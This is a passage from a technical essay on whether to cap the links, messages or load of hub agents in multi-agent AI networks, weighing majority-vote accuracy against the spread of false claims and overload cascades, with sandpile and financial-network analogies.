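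If links run in one direction, capping only outgoing links may avoid the conflict. A hub that reads from 60 agents but sends to four still needs 14 failing sources before it fails, and it can pass a false claim to only four agents. This works only if the hub compares its sources. If it accepts a claim from any single source, having 60 sources makes it more likely to accept an error.

### How the caps match the failure rules

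Table entries marked with an asterisk are based on a calculation or an argument, without direct evidence from a simulation or experiment on hubs. In all the simulations behind the other entries, nodes followed fixed rules.

| Change | Single contact | Several failing neighbours | Overload | Lost support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link cap | Slows spread if the new hubs have few links to each other* | Backfires if agents are left with 1/φ links or fewer* | Leaves less work to move when one hub fails* | Fewer agents depend on each hub* |
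| Message cap | Lowers R (simulated only without hubs)* | Mainly delays the spread* | Reduces the requests a hub sends to others* | No effect* |
| Load cap | No effect on false claims in accepted work* | No effect* | Keeps the hub running (tested only with retries or without large hubs)* | Prevents losses that start with an overloaded hub* |
| Lower holding capacity | No effect* | No effect* | Hub fails sooner and stores less load (simulated, with other changes) | More losses that start with an overloaded hub* |
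| Removing hubs | Makes wide spread much harder (simulated) | Helps at φ = 0.10, backfires at φ = 0.22 (simulated) | Can start a cascade (simulated) | Can break the network into pieces (simulated) |

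## What capping hubs costs

The case for capping hubs rests on four claims:

1. Large cascades usually pass through hubs.
2. A cap reduces what passes through a hub.
3. The work that a capped hub no longer does creates no equal risk elsewhere.
4. The harm a cap prevents is greater than the performance it costs.

Whether large cascades pass through hubs, and whether capping hubs makes cascades smaller, depends on the failure rule. Even a cap that makes cascades smaller can be a bad idea if it makes the agents' work much worse or moves the danger to another part of the network.

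### How many links accuracy needs

Niu and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how many links agents need to check their answers against one another. Each agent has its own answer and receives one from each of its d neighbours. It then takes a majority vote over these d + 1 answers, breaking ties at random. Every answer is right with the same probability p, independently of the others.

An extra answer helps only when the others are tied. With 2r answers, a tie has probability C(2r, r) × [p(1 − p)]^r, where C(2r, r) is the number of ways to choose which half is right. One more answer breaks the tie correctly with probability p, compared with ½ for a random pick. It therefore raises accuracy by

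(p − ½) × C(2r, r) × [p(1 − p)]^r

Going from an odd number of answers to an even number adds nothing, so an agent gains only from every second link. The table shows the results when each answer is right 65% of the time.

| Links per agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 82.8% |
| 12 | 87.1% |
| 16 | 90.1% |
| 31 | 95.8% |

In a team of 32 agents, reaching 90% accuracy therefore requires 16 links per agent, about half of the 31 possible. A cap of nine links would limit accuracy to 82.8%.

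This is a reason to avoid tight caps, but not to favor hubs. If every agent has exactly 16 links, the team meets the target without a hub. A star would miss it because each worker has only one link.

Hubs matter more if only the coordinator's answer counts. A coordinator with 25 workers votes over 26 answers and is right 94.0% of the time. With a cap of nine links and no other change, it would be right 82.8% of the time. Splitting the work among five coordinators with five workers each, and taking the majority of the five team votes, raises accuracy to 91.2%. This split loses some information because a narrow majority in one team counts as much as a unanimous vote in another. If the coordinators reported their vote counts instead, a vote over all 30 answers would be right 95.2% of the time.

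Suppose the team handles 1,000 tasks a day, and a cascade destroys a full day's work. The split lowers accuracy from 94.0% to 91.2%, which loses 28 correct answers a day, while a cascade loses 940. The split is therefore worth it only if it prevents about one such cascade a month. If wrong answers reach customers or damage other systems, a cascade does more harm than losing a day's work, and preventing far fewer of them would justify the split.

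### When no network is both accurate and safe

More links also make it easier for a false claim to spread by single contact. If all agents and links are alike, the four-state model gives R = qτρ(A), where q is the share of exposures that turn the reader into another spreader and τ is the number of exposures per link. The spectral radius ρ(A) is at least the average number of links per agent, so a network in which every agent has at least 16 links has an R of at least 16qτ.

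Niu and colleagues worked this out for 32 agents with τ = 0.12. The table covers networks in which every agent has the same number of links. These networks give the lowest R for a given minimum.

| q | Links per agent with R below 1 | Links that also give 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

With q = 2/3, no network meets both requirements, because R is at least 1.28 in any network that reaches the accuracy target. Either of two small changes would bring R below 1. Cutting each agent's links from 16 to 12 lowers R to 0.96, but accuracy is then 87.1%, three points below the target. Agents could keep their 16 links if better checking lowered q from 2/3 to just under 0.52.

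The conflict between accuracy and containment also depends on agents following two different rules. They take a majority vote when they compare answers, but they can adopt a false claim from one neighbour. If an agent with 16 links applied the majority rule to false claims too, it would adopt one only after nine of its neighbours had. More links would then improve both accuracy and containment. Niu and colleagues suggest measuring both in the same team of agents, which their own experiment didn't do.

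Correlated errors also reduce the accuracy gained from extra links. Suppose that all the agents give the same answer on 20% of questions, that this answer is right 65% of the time, and that the agents err independently on the rest. Accuracy with 16 links is then 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 90.1%, or 85%. A complete graph of 32 agents reaches 89.6%. If the agents all gave the same answer on 30% of questions, accuracy could not exceed 89.5%, however many agents and links there were.

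Shared errors therefore make the target harder to reach, but they reduce how much performance is lost to caps. Reducing each agent's links from 16 to eight lowers performance by 7.2 percentage points when errors are independent and by 5.8 when the agents share an answer on 20% of questions.

### What coordinators catch

A majority vote may understate the value of a coordinator, because a coordinator can look for flaws in an answer instead of just counting votes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the standard teams, three agents did the work. They worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also had some debate among themselves. When they worked separately, a program joined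 their outputs without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" of 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for a team with a coordinator and 17.2 for separate agents. They estimated it from the text that agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks and no team could fail more than 1.87 times as often. The figures therefore don't show that removing a coordinator would roughly quadruple the number of errors.

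For failed tasks, they report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply even smaller differences, as the third column shows.

| Team | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

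Amplification had no clear direct relationship with success after the researchers controlled for other factors (p = 0.66). It seemed to do more harm on tasks that single agents did well (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once. Each kind of team has one amplification value for all tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between kinds of team.

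Rates of specific errors are better evidence that coordinators catch mistakes. Agents left out necessary context 24.1% of the time when they worked separately, 11.2% in a debate and 8.3% with a coordinator. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8% to 11.5% in a debate and 9.1% with a coordinator. Numerical errors fell from 23.2% to 18.3% with either method.

Debating agents therefore avoided most of the errors that a coordinator helped avoid. Even on financial analysis, where working in teams helped most, teams with a coordinator completed only slightly more tasks (63.1%) than debating teams (60.9%), while single agents completed 34.9%. On a planning game, single agents did best, completing 56.8% of tasks, compared with 33.2% for debating teams and 28.2% for teams with a coordinator.

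Capping a coordinator may therefore do little harm if other agents take over its checks. But replacing the coordinator with debate gets harder as the team grows, because every pair of agents needs a link, and the added links give a false claim many more routes to spread. The tests also used a coordinator with only three workers, which is hardly a hub, so they don't show how well a coordinator with 25 workers would check their output.

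Capping only what the coordinator sends would avoid some of this cost, because it could still read and compare every worker's results.

### Where refused work goes

A load cap protects a hub by turning work away, but that work may overload other hubs. Suppose four coordinators each receive 70 requests a second and can handle 75. If we cap one at 50, the 20 requests it refuses go to the other three, which now receive about 77 each and fail. The capped coordinator survives, but it answers only 50 of the 280 requests that the four answered before the cap.

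Research on linked infrastructure describes the same problem. In *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017), several networks share the load of a failed line, so a failure in one can overload lines in another. *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (2015) describes a case where one network's breakdown causes a jump in failures in a second network, which keeps working and breaks down only at a higher load.

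Taking on refused work can also leave a hub running but with less spare capacity for the next failure. If each of the four coordinators had received 65 requests a second, the cap would have raised the load on the other three to 70. They would have kept working, but with half their previous spare capacity.

The strongest reply is that the first example uses caps badly. If the other three coordinators also refuse anything above 75 requests a second, all four keep running, and together they answer 275 requests a second and refuse five. This works only if the refused requests wait or lapse instead of returning immediately, so someone has to decide which work can wait.

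Replacing one large hub with five small ones that run the same model still leaves the risk that a fault in the model makes them all fail at once. If the model misreads the day's instructions on 2% of days, all five hubs fail on those days. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together on only about three days in a billion.

Running the coordinators on different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Splitting the hub can still limit failures that don't have a shared cause, such as when one coordinator crashes or receives a false message.

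### Fewer small cascades, larger rare ones

Preventing small cascades can make large ones more likely if the load that the small ones would have released keeps building up. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) showed this in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, using the same kind of sandpile model as Goh and colleagues. The model had a million nodes with three links each, and a moving grain had a 5% chance of disappearing. They controlled only how often a new grain landed on a full node and started a cascade.

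This control can't change the average number of topplings per new grain, because grains must still disappear as fast as they arrive. Each toppling removes 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 grains on average, so each new grain must cause about 1/0.15 = 6.7 topplings. The average cascade therefore has 6.7 topplings if 99% of new grains start one, but 133 if only 5% do. In the simulations, making cascades rare also made very large ones more common.

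If damage is proportional to the number of topplings, both strategies result in the same total damage. Rare, large cascades are worse if damage grows faster than cascade size. This could happen if, for example, a team can restart 50 agents at once but not 900.

This objection applies only if load leaves the network mainly through cascades. Agents normally reduce load by finishing work, and a load cap can keep work out before it builds up. The model fits better when people clear a backlog only after a failure, as may happen with unchecked claims in a shared file. Regularly checking and clearing the file would remove the backlog before a cascade.

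Links between networks involve a similar trade-off. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) simulated two sandpile networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network, and some also had one link to the other network. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the probability of more than 1,000 topplings in a given network fell by about 70%. Beyond that share, the probability rose again.

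A few links between the networks reduce large cascades because the other network usually absorbs the load it receives. With too many links, load returns more easily to the network it came from. Each new link also raises its nodes' capacity, so they can hold more load for a cascade to release. Small cascades, with up to 51 topplings, became more common with every increase in links.

A tight cap on the agents that connect two teams could therefore make small cascades rarer but large ones within each team more likely. The best number of links between networks also depends on whose risk we want to reduce. When nodes had three links within one network and four within the other, the best share of nodes with a link to the other network was about 5% for the first network and 30% for the second. Adding links between the networks made the largest cascades across the combined system slightly larger.

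However, these simulations don't give evidence against caps within a single team. Brummitt and colleagues found that adding links inside one isolated network did not reduce its large cascades. The nodes in each network also had nearly the same number of links, so there were no hubs to cap. In both sandpile studies, a node's capacity depended on its number of links, but an agent's capacity may not.

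### Ordinary failures and extreme ones

A cap that suits ordinary failures may be wrong for extreme ones. In 2015, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed this for banks that owe one another money. When losses are small compared with the banks' total spare funds, dense links spread them thinly enough for each bank to absorb its share, but when losses exceed those funds, the same links bring down banks that would have survived in a more divided network.

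We can see the same effect with ten agents. Suppose one fails and its unfinished work is split equally among its neighbours. Each of the other agents can take on ten more units of work. An agent that receives more than that also fails and passes on everything it holds. The table shows how many of the other nine agents fail.

| Links | 60 units of unfinished work | 120 units of unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
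| Ring | 9 | 9 |
| Complete graph | 0 | 9 |
| Two separate complete groups of five | 4 | 4 |

In the complete graph, nine agents can absorb 60 units (about 6.7 each) but not 120 (about 13.3 each). Capping each agent at four links, which creates the two groups, saves five agents in each large failure but loses four in each small one. If small failures are 100 times as common as large ones, the two groups lose 404 agents for every nine the complete graph loses. The cap would make sense only if losing the whole network at once did far more damage than losing the same number of agents in small failures.

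Fewer links can make small failures spread further in random networks too. *Sharp Transitions and Systemic Risk in Sparse Financial Networks* (Bendel, 2026) studies institutions that split their debts equally among their creditors. Suppose a creditor fails if it loses at least a quarter of what another institution owes in total. A failed institution can then bring down a creditor by itself only if it has four creditors or fewer. By Bendel's formula, each failure directly causes an average of 1.73 more when institutions have four creditors on average, and 0.91 when they have six. A small shock can therefore spread widely when the average is four creditors, but not when it is six.

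Bendel's work is a preprint by an independent researcher. Its proofs cover only shocks that initially hit a tiny share of a large network, so they don't show that six creditors would be safer in a large shock.

The strongest reply is to cap load instead of links. If each agent in the complete graph accepts no more than ten extra units, the nine agents absorb all 60 units in the small failure. In the large one, they accept 90 units and refuse 30, and none of them fails. A network could also keep all its links in normal use and cut them only when the unfinished work exceeds the 90 units of spare room. It would have to measure that work and cut the links before the other agents accepted it.
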